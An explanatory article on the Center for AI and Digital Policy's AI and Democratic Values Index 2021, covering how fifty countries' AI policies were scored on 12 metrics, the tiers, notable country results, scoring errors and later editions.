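# The AI and Democratic Values Index 2021: how fifty countries' AI policies were scored

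## What is the index, and why was it made?

The AI and Democratic Values Index is a comparative rating of national policies on artificial intelligence (AI). It is the work of the Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP), a non-profit research organisation in Washington, DC. CAIDP's researchers write a narrative report on each country, answer the same 12 questions about each, and turn the answers into a score and a rank. The questions, which CAIDP calls metrics, deal with human rights, the rule of law and democratic government. One is whether the public can take part in making AI policy.

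The 2021 index, the second edition, came out on 21 February 2022 and covers 50 countries, 20 more than the first. According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2022), the web page for the launch, more than 100 AI policy experts in almost 40 countries worked on it. The first edition had a research team of 23. Merve Hickok, CAIDP's research director, presented the findings, in which Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea ranked highest.

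### Editions and dates

CAIDP named its early editions after the year they covered, so the "2021" index was published in 2022. In slides from November 2021, CAIDP's founder, Marc Rotenberg, still promised this second edition for December. According to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2023), the next edition, the "2022" index, appeared on 10 April 2023. Its executive summary is headed "The 2023 Edition". In 2025, CAIDP began naming the index after its year of publication.

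CAIDP's launch page for the 2021 edition dates the first edition to 2020, while CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2025) dates it to 2021. The earlier date is right, since the first edition's foreword and preface are both dated December 2020.

| Year covered | Published | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | December 2020 | 30 |
| 2021 | 21 February 2022 | 50 |
| 2022 | 10 April 2023 | 75 |
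| 2023 | 2024 | 80 |
| 2024 | 3 April 2025 | 80 |

The series continues, and the 2026 index rates 90 countries. In what follows, "2020 edition" and "2021 edition" refer to the year covered.

### From privacy surveys to an AI index

Rotenberg came to AI from privacy law. He led the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a research and advocacy group, from 1994 to 2020, according to InfluenceWatch's *Center for AI and Digital Policy (CAIDP)*. In a press release of 1 July 2020, the Michael Dukakis Institute (2020), a Boston policy organisation under the former Massachusetts governor Michael Dukakis, announced that Rotenberg would join it to launch a new centre on AI policy. One of the two tasks it announced was to assess countries' AI practices. The first index came out five months later, written by volunteers who met weekly to review one another's draft country reports.

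In the preface to CAIDP's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2020), Rotenberg traced the index back to *Privacy and Human Rights*, a survey of national privacy laws that a few campaigners had started almost 30 years before. The US State Department publishes annual reports on human rights in other countries, which at the time included a single question about privacy. The campaigners took that question, added their own, and did independent research. Their survey grew from a couple of dozen stapled pages to more than 1,100 pages with 6,000 footnotes in its last edition, in 2006. By then the project had several hundred experts in over 50 countries.

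The AI index took over the main parts of that design: recognised international norms as the starting point, a network of outside experts, and a documented report for each country. But the early surveys left readers to judge whether a country's practices were good or bad, and ratings and rankings came only later, while CAIDP scored countries from its first edition. The choice of norms therefore matters more than it did in the early privacy work, because a country's rank depends on it.

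The full title of the first edition was *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values: The AI Social Contract Index 2020*. The subtitle came from the "Social Contract for the Age of AI", a proposal for international rules on AI from the Boston Global Forum, another organisation that Dukakis chaired. Dukakis wrote in the foreword that the index would measure progress towards shared goals. Rotenberg's slides of November 2021 still called the new edition "AISCI-2021", but CAIDP dropped the "Social Contract" name before publication.

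By then CAIDP had left its parent organisation, or was about to. In its newsletter of early 2021, CAIDP (2022) described itself as a project of the Michael Dukakis Institute and asked donors to send money there. The institute advertised an event on 7 April 2021 under both names. CAIDP had incorporated separately in Washington, DC, by 20 December 2021, when it received tax-exempt status as a charity. The 2021 edition was thus the first that CAIDP published as a separate organisation. The change probably explains why some reference pages, such as ICANNWiki's *Center for AI and Digital Policy*, give 2021 as its founding year.

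### What governments say and what they do

Rotenberg explained the purpose of the index by distinguishing endorsement from implementation. A government endorses a principle such as fairness when it formally supports a text containing it, and implements the principle when it passes laws, sets up agencies or changes its own conduct accordingly. "Endorsement is easy to measure; implementation, not so much," he wrote in the 2020 preface. He hoped that drawing attention to the gap between the two would help close it.

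By 2021, more than fifty nations had signed up to the OECD or G20 principles for AI, according to TU Wien's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* (2021), which announced a talk by Rotenberg. A list of signatories could therefore show little about how governments differed. Pam Dixon, who runs the World Privacy Forum and contributed to both editions of the index, made the same case in the forum's *WPF commends CAIDP’s AI and Democratic Values Index* (2022). She wanted to compare AI strategies "on the books" with what happens "on the ground" over time.

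Boston Global Forum's *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values Index 2021* (2022) quotes Rotenberg as saying, when the 2021 edition came out, that CAIDP also examined whether countries would draw "red lines" around particular uses of AI, such as facial recognition in public spaces. A government can lose credit for allowing facial recognition even if it never promised to restrict it, so the index reflects CAIDP's view of what a democratic AI policy should include as well as whether governments keep their promises.

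CAIDP leaves out most of what other AI rankings count. Its 2020 edition excludes patents, publications, investment and effects on employment because it considers them measures of the AI economy. A country can therefore lead the world in AI research and still rank low. The executive summary of CAIDP's 2022 edition, *Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values 2022* (2023), repeats the exclusion in the same words. The index doesn't score companies either. CAIDP wrote in its 2021 newsletter that it uses the phrase "AI policy" to keep its attention on governments, legislation and the role of advocacy groups.

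### Which countries

For the 2020 edition, CAIDP selected the 25 largest economies by gross domestic product, which were Australia, Belgium, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, India, Indonesia, Italy, Japan, South Korea, Mexico, the Netherlands, Poland, Russia, Saudi Arabia, Spain, Sweden, Switzerland, Taiwan, Thailand, Turkey, the United Kingdom and the United States. It added five countries that it considered "high impact", which were Estonia, Israel, Kazakhstan, Rwanda and Singapore. Anyone can check the selection by GDP, but the choice of the other five was a judgement, and the report's summary gives no measure of "high impact".

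CAIDP announced the move from 30 to 50 countries in 2022 but gave no comparable rule for choosing the new ones. Rotenberg had listed "more countries to cover" among the tasks left over from the first edition, and a team more than four times as large made the expansion feasible. Since the index already included the 25 largest economies, the 20 additions had to come almost entirely from smaller ones. The 2021 edition is therefore more representative of the world than the 2020 edition, though it still covers only about a quarter of all states.

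### The texts behind the questions

CAIDP judges countries against seven main texts or groups of texts. They differ a good deal in legal force and in who wrote them.

The United Nations General Assembly adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights in 1948. CAIDP chose it as the most widely recognised statement of fundamental rights. The old privacy surveys also grew out of a State Department question based on Article 12 of the Declaration, which covers interference with privacy.

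The OECD/G20 AI Principles call for trustworthy AI that is fair, transparent, secure and accountable. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in May 2019, and the G20 group of large economies endorsed them later that year. CAIDP argued in 2020 that, of hundreds of ethical frameworks, only this one had significantly shaped what national governments do. A government can support the principles without being democratic, since the G20 includes China, Russia and Saudi Arabia.

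All member states of UNESCO, the UN agency for education, science and culture, adopted the **Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence** in November 2021, according to UNESCO's *Artificial Intelligence and Democracy*. The Recommendation covers similar ground to the OECD text but opposes social scoring (rating citizens by their behaviour) and mass surveillance more strongly. It arrived late in the year under review, and CAIDP modified the metrics to account for it.

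The **General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR)** is the European Union's data protection law, in force since 2018. Article 22 gives people a right, with exceptions, not to be subject to decisions that a machine makes alone and that significantly affect them. It applies whether or not the decisions involve AI.

The Council of Europe opened Convention 108, the first binding international treaty on personal data, for signature in 1981. The Council is a human rights organisation, separate from the EU, that had 47 member states in 2021. It modernised the convention in 2018, and 42 states had signed the amendments by November 2020. Article 9 of the modernised version gives people a right to know the reasoning behind data processing whose results apply to them, which is close to what CAIDP means by algorithmic transparency.

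Civil society groups and computer scientists, including Rotenberg, produced the Universal Guidelines for AI in October 2018. The 12 guidelines include a right to have a human make the final decision, a duty to avoid unfair bias, a ban on social scoring by governments, and a duty to shut a system down if people can no longer control it. They have no legal force and are stricter than most of what governments have agreed among themselves.

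The Global Privacy Assembly is the worldwide network of data protection authorities, the public bodies that enforce privacy law. CAIDP used two of its resolutions, one on AI and ethics and one on AI and accountability. Because regulators wrote the resolutions, a country's support comes from its privacy authority and may not reflect the views of its ministers.

Only the GDPR and the Council of Europe convention create binding legal duties, and both originated in Europe. CAIDP's 2020 finding that AI safeguards "build on data protection law" fits this selection and the backgrounds of the people who made the finding, many of whom had worked on privacy for years.

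### The policy events of 2021

CAIDP picked out ten developments for the launch of the 2021 edition, starting with new rules. One was the UNESCO Recommendation, which CAIDP said had "banned" social scoring and mass surveillance. That overstates its force, because states can disregard it without legal penalty. Another was the EU's proposed AI Act, which the European Commission published in April 2021. The proposal sorted AI systems by risk. It would ban a few uses, impose strict duties on high-risk systems and impose light duties on most others. Angela Merkel, then Germany's chancellor, had called for an AI law modelled on the GDPR in 2019, and the Commission had consulted on the idea in a white paper in February 2020.

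The Council of Europe was meanwhile working towards a treaty. Its parliamentary assembly had warned in October 2020 that soft law and self-regulation were not enough to protect human rights, and an expert committee was studying what a binding text might contain. CAIDP joined that committee as an observer in February 2021, so it took part in some of the events it reported. CAIDP reported in 2024 that the EU had finalised the AI Act and that 41 countries had endorsed the Council of Europe convention, the first legally binding treaty on AI.

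Other items on the list concern growing agreement between governments. CAIDP noted continued work to implement the OECD principles and a G7 statement supporting algorithmic transparency as a remedy for bias. It welcomed a more open policy process in the United States, where officials had begun to use the term "democratic values" when discussing AI, and saw the US and the EU moving towards a common position. At their Rome summit, G20 leaders also promised to advance their AI principles. The *2021 G20 Rome Summit Final Compliance Report* (G20 Research Group, 2022) quotes the pledge, which included a proviso about the needs of small firms and start-ups.

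The remaining three are less hopeful. China had begun to regulate AI, but CAIDP thought it was unclear whether anyone independent would oversee the rules. United Nations talks on lethal autonomous weapons, which can select and attack targets without a human decision, ended without agreement. CAIDP also expected a growing worldwide fight over facial recognition.

CAIDP's advice to governments changed little over these years. The 2020 edition makes five recommendations. Countries should adopt national AI policies that implement democratic values, and should ensure public participation and independent oversight. They should guarantee fairness, accountability and transparency in all AI systems, and apply those principles when they buy or build AI for public services. The fifth recommendation, and the most specific, is to halt facial recognition for mass surveillance. Rotenberg presented the same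 five in November 2021, shortly before the second edition. The 2022 index repeats them unchanged and adds three on subjects from the 2021 list of events: curtail lethal autonomous weapons, start implementing the UNESCO Recommendation, and establish a binding international convention on AI.

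## How does a country get its score?

CAIDP's researchers answer each of the 12 questions about a country with Y (yes), P (partly) or N (no). A Y earns one point, a P half a point and an N nothing. The score is the sum:

score = number of Y + 0.5 × number of P

Every question has the same weight, and totals can range from 0 to 12. CAIDP sorts the countries into five tiers by their totals. It still used this formula in 2025, according to *The State of the Art of Existing AI Indexes* (Puerta Pereira, 2025). Other indexes can be far more elaborate, such as the news company Tortoise Media's Global AI Index, which combines 122 weighted indicators.

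### The questions in the 2020 edition

The table lists the questions and tests from the 2020 edition, slightly shortened. CAIDP has since changed some of them. The last column shows how many of that year's 30 countries CAIDP gave a Y, P or N, in that order.

| | Question | Y | P | N | 2020 answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q1 | Has the country endorsed the OECD/G20 AI Principles? | Endorsed | Not used | Not endorsed | 25, 0, 5 |
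| Q2 | Is it implementing them? | Full implementation | Partial implementation | No test stated | 0, 29, 1 |
| Q3 | Has it endorsed the Universal Declaration of Human Rights? | Endorsed | Saudi Arabia only | Not endorsed | 29, 1, 0 |
| Q4 | Is it implementing the Declaration? | Widely recognised for defending human rights | Partial compliance | No test stated | 21, 9, 0 |
| Q5 | Is there a process for meaningful public participation in national AI policy? | Good opportunities | Weaker opportunities | No test stated | 12, 12, 6 |
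| Q6 | Are materials on AI policies and practices readily available to the public? | No separate test; answers often match Q5 | Same | Same | 16, 11, 3 |
| Q7 | Is there an independent agency or mechanism for AI oversight? | Strong, broad oversight | Weaker or narrower oversight | No test stated | 8, 18, 4 |
| Q8 | Does national AI policy include fairness, accountability, transparency, the rule of law and fundamental rights? | Full endorsement | Partial endorsement | No test stated | 15, 11, 4 |
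| Q9 | Is there a legal right to algorithmic transparency? | Subject to the GDPR or signatory of the modernised Convention 108 | No test stated | No test stated | 12, 9, 9 |
| Q10 | Has the country supported the Universal Guidelines for AI? | Not available | Has limited certain AI uses | Likely if it has done little on AI policy | 0, 13, 17 |
| Q11 | Has it supported the Social Contract for the Age of AI? | Not available | Has similar policies | Likely if it has done little on AI policy | 0, 10, 20 |
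| Q12 | Has its data protection authority sponsored the 2018 and 2020 Global Privacy Assembly resolutions? | Both | One | Neither, or not represented | 6, 3, 21 |

The answers to Q1, Q3 and Q12 are matters of public record. A country could get a Y on Q1 as an OECD member, as a non-member that had signed up to the principles, or as a G20 member. The only difficult case on Q3 was Saudi Arabia, which never endorsed the Universal Declaration. CAIDP gave it a P because it belongs to the United Nations and has accepted some human rights obligations.

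A score can be wrong even when the question is a matter of record. The Global Privacy Assembly (2020) listed the Australian Information Commissioner's office among the co-sponsors of its resolution on AI and accountability. Under CAIDP's test, co-sponsorship earns at least a P on Q12, but Australia got an N. A P would have added half a point, raising Australia's total from 8.5 to 9.0, level with France and Spain.

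A country's answer on Q9 also depends mostly on its legal commitments. CAIDP gave a Y to countries under the GDPR or the modernised Convention 108, and left for a later review whether they had implemented the right. It also considered other national laws. Eleven of the 12 countries with a Y were European, and the twelfth was Singapore.

Q8 measures what a government has written in its own strategy. Endorsing the OECD principles implies support for all five goals, but CAIDP wanted national policy to state them explicitly. China, Russia and Turkey each got a Y. The editors seem to have been unsure what the question should cover, because the published list of metrics still includes a bracketed note in which they ask whether it means implementation, legal force or enforcement.

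Q5, Q6 and Q7 require the most judgement because a Y differs from a P in quality. On public participation, the researchers asked whether a government had held a formal consultation, whether the policy reflected the views of people AI might affect, and whether those people could keep contributing as the policy developed. CAIDP named some countries as models. Switzerland had an unusually high level of public engagement. Germany's national AI platform, Plattform Lernende Systeme, published a map of AI developments by region. In France, both the data protection authority (the CNIL) and the Defender of Rights could oversee AI.

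The United States' scores show how CAIDP graded mixed evidence. CAIDP credited the federal government with asking for public comment on AI rules. But the National Security Commission on AI, which advised the government, had tried to keep its deliberations secret until a court ordered it to open its records and meetings. The country got a P on Q5. The commission also kept documents on a Google drive instead of an agency website. CAIDP's guidance on Q6 covers whether a public agency or a private company holds the materials, but the United States still got a Y. It got a P on Q7. It had no federal privacy agency, and the Federal Trade Commission had not acted on several complaints about commercial AI.

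These links between facts and letter scores are partly inference, because the short evaluation at the end of each country report "does not precisely track the metrics," according to CAIDP. A reader who wants to know why a country got a P has to work it out from the narrative.

Some questions influence the ranking more than others, even though all have equal weight. On Q2 and Q3, 29 of the 30 countries got the same answer, so those questions barely affected anyone's position. Points had the highest variance on Q9 and Q12, which both concern data protection. A country with strong privacy law and an active privacy authority therefore had an advantage.

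### How researchers find the answers

The researchers work from public documents. For the 2020 edition they searched online for "AI" or "artificial intelligence" together with words such as "ethics", "legislation", "strategy" and "poll". They used official sources, news reports, and work by think tanks and other bodies not directly aligned with governments. CAIDP acknowledged that there was far more information about what governments intended to do than about what they had done. It urged governments to set up independent agencies that would report on progress every year, partly to give later editions better information to compare.

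For Q2, the team started with the OECD's own tracking of its principles, but found it "mostly anecdotal and inconclusive" and turned to government documents, news articles and reports by non-governmental organisations. Some governments carried out the principles without mentioning them, which made the evidence harder to find. CAIDP also had a fourth code, U, for unclear implementation. A U scored zero, but the score could rise if evidence turned up. No country has a U in the final grid.

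For human rights in general, CAIDP relied on the findings of Freedom House, which scores countries on political rights and civil liberties, and of the campaign groups Human Rights Watch and Amnesty International. The 2020 edition gave no formula for turning these findings into a letter. For example, Freedom House gave the United States 86 out of 100, and the country got a Y on Q4, although its country report repeated Freedom House's concerns about the political process.

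The 2020 team could read 12 languages, including Mandarin, Russian, Turkish and Uyghur, but it preferred English publications, which it thought the international community would treat as authoritative. It sometimes translated documents with a machine tool such as DeepL or Google Translate, and noted this in the footnote. CAIDP respected governments' practice of publishing in their own language, but noted that the lack of an English version could make independent evaluation harder. Governments that publish in English may therefore find it easier to get credit for what they do.

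The team reviewed drafts every week, and CAIDP also sent material to outside experts. It thanked 23 of them by name, including the privacy scholar Graham Greenleaf and the computer scientist Ben Shneiderman, and thanked several others who asked to remain anonymous. The team spent several meetings on the method and revised the questions as the research went on. In describing its method, CAIDP does not say who decided when reviewers disagreed about a letter.

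Later editions had a more uniform format. For the 2022 edition, CAIDP gave every country report the same headings and made sure each took account of the relevant regional agreements, which makes it easier to compare countries on a given point.

### A worked example, and the limit on scores

Germany had the highest score in the 2020 edition. These were its answers:

| Q1 | Q2 | Q3 | Q4 | Q5 | Q6 | Q7 | Q8 | Q9 | Q10 | Q11 | Q12 |
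|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Y | P | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | Y | P | P | Y |

Nine Y answers make 9 points and three P answers make 1.5, so Germany scored 10.5.

Germany fell a point and a half short of a perfect score, but this was the highest score CAIDP was prepared to give. Germany's three P answers were on Q2, Q10 and Q11, where no country got a Y. CAIDP ruled out a Y on Q10 and Q11 from the start because governments had no formal way to endorse the Universal Guidelines or the Social Contract. The most a country could get on those two questions was a P, for policies in the same spirit, such as a ban on social scoring.

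Q2 was different because a Y was possible in principle, but CAIDP judged that no country had fully implemented the OECD principles. A country that had done so could have scored 11.0, but none could have scored 12. The practical maximum in 2020 was therefore 10.5, which is a better benchmark for that year's scores than 12. Canada's 9.5, for instance, was one point below it.

### The five tiers

CAIDP grouped the 2020 totals as follows, with Tier I the highest.

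| Tier | Scores in the 2020 ranking | Countries |
|---|---|---|
| I | 10.5 | 1 |
| II | 8.5 to 9.5 | 9 |
| III | 6.0 to 7.5 | 11 |
| IV | 5.0 to 5.5 | 6 |
| V | 2.5 to 3.5 | 3 |

CAIDP set no numerical thresholds for the tiers. It described them as "a normalized distribution" with Tier III, coloured yellow, as the median. A country's tier therefore shows how it compares with the others in that edition, not whether it met a fixed standard. The same score could put a country in a different tier once CAIDP adds more countries.

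Most adjacent tiers are at least a point apart, but only half a point separates Tier III from Tier IV. Israel, with 6.0, was in Tier III, and Indonesia, with 5.5, was in Tier IV, so a different answer to one question could have closed the gap.

Errors of addition are therefore important. In the 2020 grid, 28 of the 30 rows add up correctly. Italy's answers come to 9.5, but CAIDP printed 9.0. Russia's come to 6.0, which would have matched the lowest scores in Tier III, but CAIDP printed 5.0 and put the country in Tier IV. Two other countries have different scores in the grid and the ranking. Poland has 7.0 in the grid and 6.5 in the ranking, and Turkey has 5.0 and 5.5. Both countries would stay in the same tier with either score.

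### What changed after 2020

For the 2021 edition, CAIDP changed its questions to reflect the UNESCO Recommendation and reviewed the ratings of the countries it had already covered. Neither its spring 2022 newsletter nor its launch page specifies which question changed.

Q11, on the Social Contract for the Age of AI, is the question most likely to have been replaced or absorbed by a new one on UNESCO. CAIDP kept to 12 questions, so it could not have added one without removing or merging another. It had also just dropped the Social Contract from the title of the index. The World Privacy Forum described the 2021 edition as based on the OECD/G20 AI Principles, the Universal Declaration and the UNESCO Recommendation, and did not mention the Social Contract. This is good circumstantial evidence, but it does not confirm that Q11 was the question that changed.

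The new question probably asked whether a country had endorsed the Recommendation. The Recommendation was only three months old when the 2021 edition came out, so countries had had little time to implement it, and CAIDP didn't announce implementation as a new metric until a year later. If so, almost any UNESCO member could get a full point. In the previous edition, no country could get more than half a point for supporting the Social Contract, and 20 of the 30 countries got nothing. A country's score could therefore rise by as much as one point between the two editions without any change in its own AI policy.

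The limit of 10.5 would also have risen. Q2 probably still limited scores in 2021, because CAIDP listed four countries' top marks on that question among the changes in the next edition. If Q10 also stayed the same and a UNESCO question replaced Q11, the highest practical score in 2021 was 11.0.

The changes for the 2022 edition are better documented. CAIDP began to score whether countries were implementing the UNESCO Recommendation. It added a 2022 resolution on the use of personal information in facial recognition to the privacy resolutions behind Q12. It also tied the answer on implementing the Universal Declaration to Freedom House's three categories, "Free", "Partly Free" and "Not Free". This left less room for judgement. It may also have lowered some scores, because no country had received an N on this question in 2020, when even China and Saudi Arabia got a P.

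Only Canada, France, Japan and South Korea received top marks for implementing the OECD principles. CAIDP gave them these marks because they had been "central to the development and implementation" of the framework. In 2020 it had looked for evidence of full implementation and found none in any country. A country can help write principles without carrying them out at home, so the new reason blurs the distinction between endorsement and implementation on which Rotenberg had built the index. The extra half point also went to countries already near the top, including Canada, Japan and South Korea, three of the four that CAIDP named as leaders that year.

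For the 2023 edition, CAIDP made its scoring of UNESCO implementation more detailed and added a new Global Privacy Assembly resolution on generative AI (systems that produce text, images or other content).

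## Which countries ranked highest and lowest, and what changed from 2020?

Canada, Germany, Italy and South Korea formed Tier I of the 2021 edition. CAIDP's press release listed them alphabetically without scores, so it doesn't show which came first. South Korea's Ministry of Science and ICT announced the country's result two days after the launch. Kim, in *South Korea, the Country That Best Harmonizes Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values*, reported that South Korea had scored 11 points and that Tier II had 12 countries and Tier III had 19. That leaves 15 of the fifty countries for Tiers IV and V.

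| Tier | 2020 edition | 2021 edition | Countries named for 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 1 (3%) | 4 (8%) | Canada, Germany, Italy, South Korea |
| II | 9 (30%) | 12 (24%) | Australia, France, Japan, Spain, United Kingdom |
| III | 11 (37%) | 19 (38%) | India, Singapore, United States |
| IV and V | 9 (30%) | 15 (30%) | None |

The only score Kim gives is South Korea's. Neither account gives scores for the other 49 countries or tiers for 38 of them. Kazakhstan came last in 2020 with 2.5 points, but neither account names the country that came last in 2021.

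The share of countries in each tier changed little as the index grew. The top two tiers held 33% of countries in 2020 and 32% in 2021, and the bottom two held 30% in both years. A country could therefore gain points in 2021 and stay in the same tier if other countries gained as many.

All 12 countries that Kim names were in the 2020 edition, so none of the 20 new countries reached Tier I, and at least 13 of them were in Tier III or lower. According to the press release, which the World Privacy Forum reprinted in part, CAIDP found "wide disparities" between countries on data privacy, algorithmic transparency and public participation.

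### Countries in both editions

The table compares eight countries that CAIDP rated in both years.

| Country | 2020 score | 2020 tier | 2021 tier | 2021 score and change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 10.5 | I | I | Not reported |
| Canada | 9.5 | II | I | Not reported |
| France | 9.0 | II | II | Not reported |
| Italy | 9.0 | II | I | Not reported |
| Spain | 9.0 | II | II | Not reported |
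| Australia | 8.5 | II | II | Not reported |
| South Korea | 8.5 | II | I | 11.0 (+2.5) |
| United States | 7.5 | III | III | Not reported |

Three of the eight climbed a tier and none fell. A country's score could change because its government adopted a new policy, CAIDP changed a question, or CAIDP reassessed old facts while reviewing its earlier ratings. The press release doesn't separate these causes, but the 2020 answers can narrow them down for some countries.

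The Michael Dukakis Institute's *CAIDP publishes Artificial Intelligence and Democratic Values* attributes Germany's first place in 2020 partly to strong data protection and a high level of public participation in AI policy. If CAIDP replaced the question on the Social Contract for the Age of AI with one on endorsing the UNESCO Recommendation and kept Germany's other answers the same, Germany's score rose to 11.0, tying it with South Korea, without any new German policy.

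### South Korea

South Korea's score rose from 8.5 in 2020 to 11 in 2021, with ten full marks and two partial ones, according to Kim. Replacing the Social Contract question with the UNESCO question would have added either half a point or a full point, since no country had more than a partial mark (P) for the Social Contract in 2020. At least 1.5 points of the rise must have come from other questions.

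South Korea probably gained some of its points on algorithmic transparency, where it was not among the 12 countries with a Y in 2020. One of its two partial marks in 2021 must have been for implementing the OECD principles, because CAIDP announced its top mark there only in the next edition. The other was probably for supporting the Universal Guidelines, where CAIDP had ruled out a Y in 2020. If so, South Korea had full marks on everything else, including transparency. The country is outside both the GDPR and Convention 108, so CAIDP must have either credited a Korean law or relaxed its test.

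Either new policies or a more generous reading of South Korea's existing ones could explain up to two points of the increase. Kim's article doesn't link the result to any particular measure. It quotes the science minister, Lim Hye-sook, who promised to "continue to promote the ethical development and use of AI".

### Why Italy moved up and France and Spain didn't

CAIDP printed a 2020 score of 9.0 for Italy, France and Spain, but Italy's correct total was 9.5, the same as Canada's. CAIDP had a chance to correct the error when it reviewed its earlier ratings for the 2021 edition.

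This may be enough to explain the result. If all four countries gained the same amount from the UNESCO question and nothing else changed, Canada and Italy would still have been level, with France and Spain half a point behind. CAIDP would then only have had to draw the line between Tier I and Tier II in that gap. This explanation doesn't require a new policy in Italy or a failure in France or Spain, although CAIDP may also have changed other answers.

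Italy also held the G20 presidency in 2021, and CAIDP might have given it some credit for the Rome summit's pledge on the AI principles. This seems less likely, because Italy was not among the four countries that received CAIDP's top marks in the 2022 edition for implementing those principles.

### The United States

The press release for the 2021 edition included the line "US Makes Progress as Concerns about China Remain", but the United States stayed in Tier III. In 2020 it had scored 7.5 points, the highest in that tier and one point below the lowest score in Tier II.

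The progress that CAIDP described was mostly in how the government made policy. A more open process could have raised the country's public participation score from P to Y, but that would have added only half a point. CAIDP also welcomed the adoption of the phrase "democratic values", but this is closer to endorsement than to implementation, and it would not have directly earned points on any of the 12 questions in the 2020 edition. The country still had no federal privacy agency, which had counted against it on oversight.

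The UNESCO question probably lowered the United States' ranking. The country left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and did not rejoin until 2023, so it was not a member when UNESCO adopted the Recommendation in November 2021. Most of its competitors were members and could get a full point for endorsing the Recommendation.

As a result, the United States could improve its policies and still fall in the ranking. In 2020, ten countries scored higher than the United States. In 2021, at least 16 did, counting only those in the top two tiers. At least six of those 16 were either new to the index or had not outscored the United States in 2020.

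### China

China scored 5.0 in 2020, which put it in Tier IV. At least three of the five points were for formal commitments: endorsing the OECD/G20 AI Principles as a G20 member, endorsing the Universal Declaration, and including principles such as fairness and accountability in its national AI policy.

By the time the 2021 edition came out, China had begun to pass binding rules. Its Personal Information Protection Law took effect in November 2021, and rules on recommendation algorithms, the systems that choose what users see online, were due to follow in March 2022. The Cyberspace Administration of China, a state body that also oversees internet censorship, leads enforcement of both. The headline of Boston Global Forum's announcement gave CAIDP's verdict that the new regulation "leaves open questions about independent oversight".

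New rules might have done little for China's score because CAIDP did not ask in 2020 whether a country had an AI law. It did ask whether a country had an independent agency or mechanism for oversight, but a regulator that answers to the government it is meant to check is unlikely to qualify. However, the new privacy law gives people a right to an explanation of some automated decisions, which could have helped China on algorithmic transparency.

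China could also have earned up to a full point on the UNESCO question because it was one of the member states that adopted the Recommendation, although the text opposes social scoring and mass surveillance. Dukakis's foreword to CAIDP's 2020 edition had singled out Chinese social scoring as a practice that civil society groups wanted governments to ban. Neither Kim nor the press release gives China's tier for 2021.

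### Later editions

Canada is the only country that CAIDP has placed among the leaders in every edition since 2021. The table labels each edition by the year it covers, though CAIDP calls the last two the 2025 and 2026 indexes.

| Year covered | Countries | Leaders |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 30 | Germany |
| 2021 | 50 | Canada, Germany, Italy, South Korea |
| 2022 | 75 | Canada, Japan, South Korea, Colombia |
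| 2023 | 80 | Canada, Japan, South Korea, Colombia, Slovenia, Netherlands |
| 2024 | 80 | Canada, Japan, South Korea, Netherlands, United Kingdom |
| 2025 | 90 | Canada, Japan, Netherlands, Norway, Switzerland, United Kingdom |

Germany and Italy were no longer among the named leaders in the 2022 edition, and Japan moved up from Tier II. In the same edition, CAIDP gave Japan the top mark for implementing the OECD principles because it had helped create them. Herald Business traces this role to 2016, when Japan held the G7 presidency and put AI governance on the group's agenda. France got the same mark but did not join the leaders, so it must have lost points elsewhere.

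CAIDP named Colombia last of the four leaders for 2022, out of alphabetical order, which suggests that it scored a little lower than the other three. Neither Colombia nor Slovenia was in the 2020 edition. CAIDP added Slovenia to the leaders for 2023, but it was no longer among them a year later. Smaller countries can evidently reach the top quickly, but CAIDP doesn't explain in the press releases how these two did it.

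By 2025, the editors presented the spread of AI policy beyond Europe and North America as a main finding. *Key Findings from the Artificial Intelligence and Democracy Values Index* (Yoder and Randolph, 2025) reports that 64% of the countries with "meaningful AI policies" were in Africa, Asia, Latin America and the Caribbean, the Middle East and Oceania. This may reflect which countries CAIDP covers more than their policies. The index had 80 countries that year, and 51 of 80 is 64%, so the figure could simply be the share of rated countries in those regions.

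The 2026 index moved South Korea down from Tier I to Tier II, even though the comprehensive AI law its parliament passed in December 2024 had taken effect in January 2026. Herald Business reports that one important reason Japan stayed in Tier I is that it signed the Council of Europe's AI treaty, and that CAIDP has urged South Korea to sign too. By then, endorsing the treaty was one of the index's 12 metrics. The article wrongly calls this South Korea's first time in Tier II, where the country had also been in 2020.

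Comparing Canada with South Korea shows that a country without a general AI law can outrank one that has such a law. Canada kept its place in Tier I even though its proposed Artificial Intelligence and Data Act failed to pass. Rotenberg (2026), in *Internationalization vs. Sovereignty in AI Governance*, attributed this to Canada's "existing strengths", citing its signature of the treaty, its rules on automated decisions by public bodies, and a privacy commissioner who had investigated companies including OpenAI.

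China was in Tier IV in the 2026 index, as it had been in 2020. In several editions, CAIDP had reported new Chinese rules on data protection, AI and deepfakes (realistic fake images, video or audio), but Rotenberg described the latest rules as a matter of state control and content moderation with limited algorithmic transparency. India was also in Tier IV, down from Tier III in 2021.

CAIDP continued to report progress in the United States after 2021. It noted the government's AI Bill of Rights, a non-binding set of principles, in the 2022 edition, and rules for federal agencies' use of AI in the 2023 edition. In the 2026 index, it downgraded the country to Tier III. Rotenberg's reasons included the Trump administration's repeal of President Biden's executive order on AI in January 2025, its withdrawal from 66 international organisations, and its cuts to AI safety research at federal agencies.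 The United States had also been in Tier III in 2020 and 2021, so it must have risen at least one tier before the downgrade.

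## How far can the scores be trusted?

Published comment on the index is mostly favourable, and a detailed critique of its scoring is hard to find. Some of the praise comes from people who worked on it. CAIDP's page for the 2022 edition carries two endorsements, from Wonki Min and Oreste Pollicino, who were both on the 2020 research team. Other endorsements come from academics not listed as members of that team. Justin Longo of the University of Regina, quoted on CAIDP's page for the 2025 index, called the country reports "an extremely valuable collection of case studies". His endorsement, like several others, is more about the reports than the scores.

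Journalists and researchers use the index. Whitford (2026), in *States help buoy US's ranking in global AI policy index*, calls it "a prominent annual report". *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) averages the CAIDP score with up to six other measures to produce a mark for democracy and AI governance. One of those measures is whether a country has an AI regulator. CAIDP also scores oversight, so the paper partly double-counts it. Any error in CAIDP's scores also carries over into the paper's.

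CAIDP printed all 360 answers behind the 2020 scores, so readers can recalculate the scores under different assumptions. The calculations in this section use those answers unless they refer to another edition.

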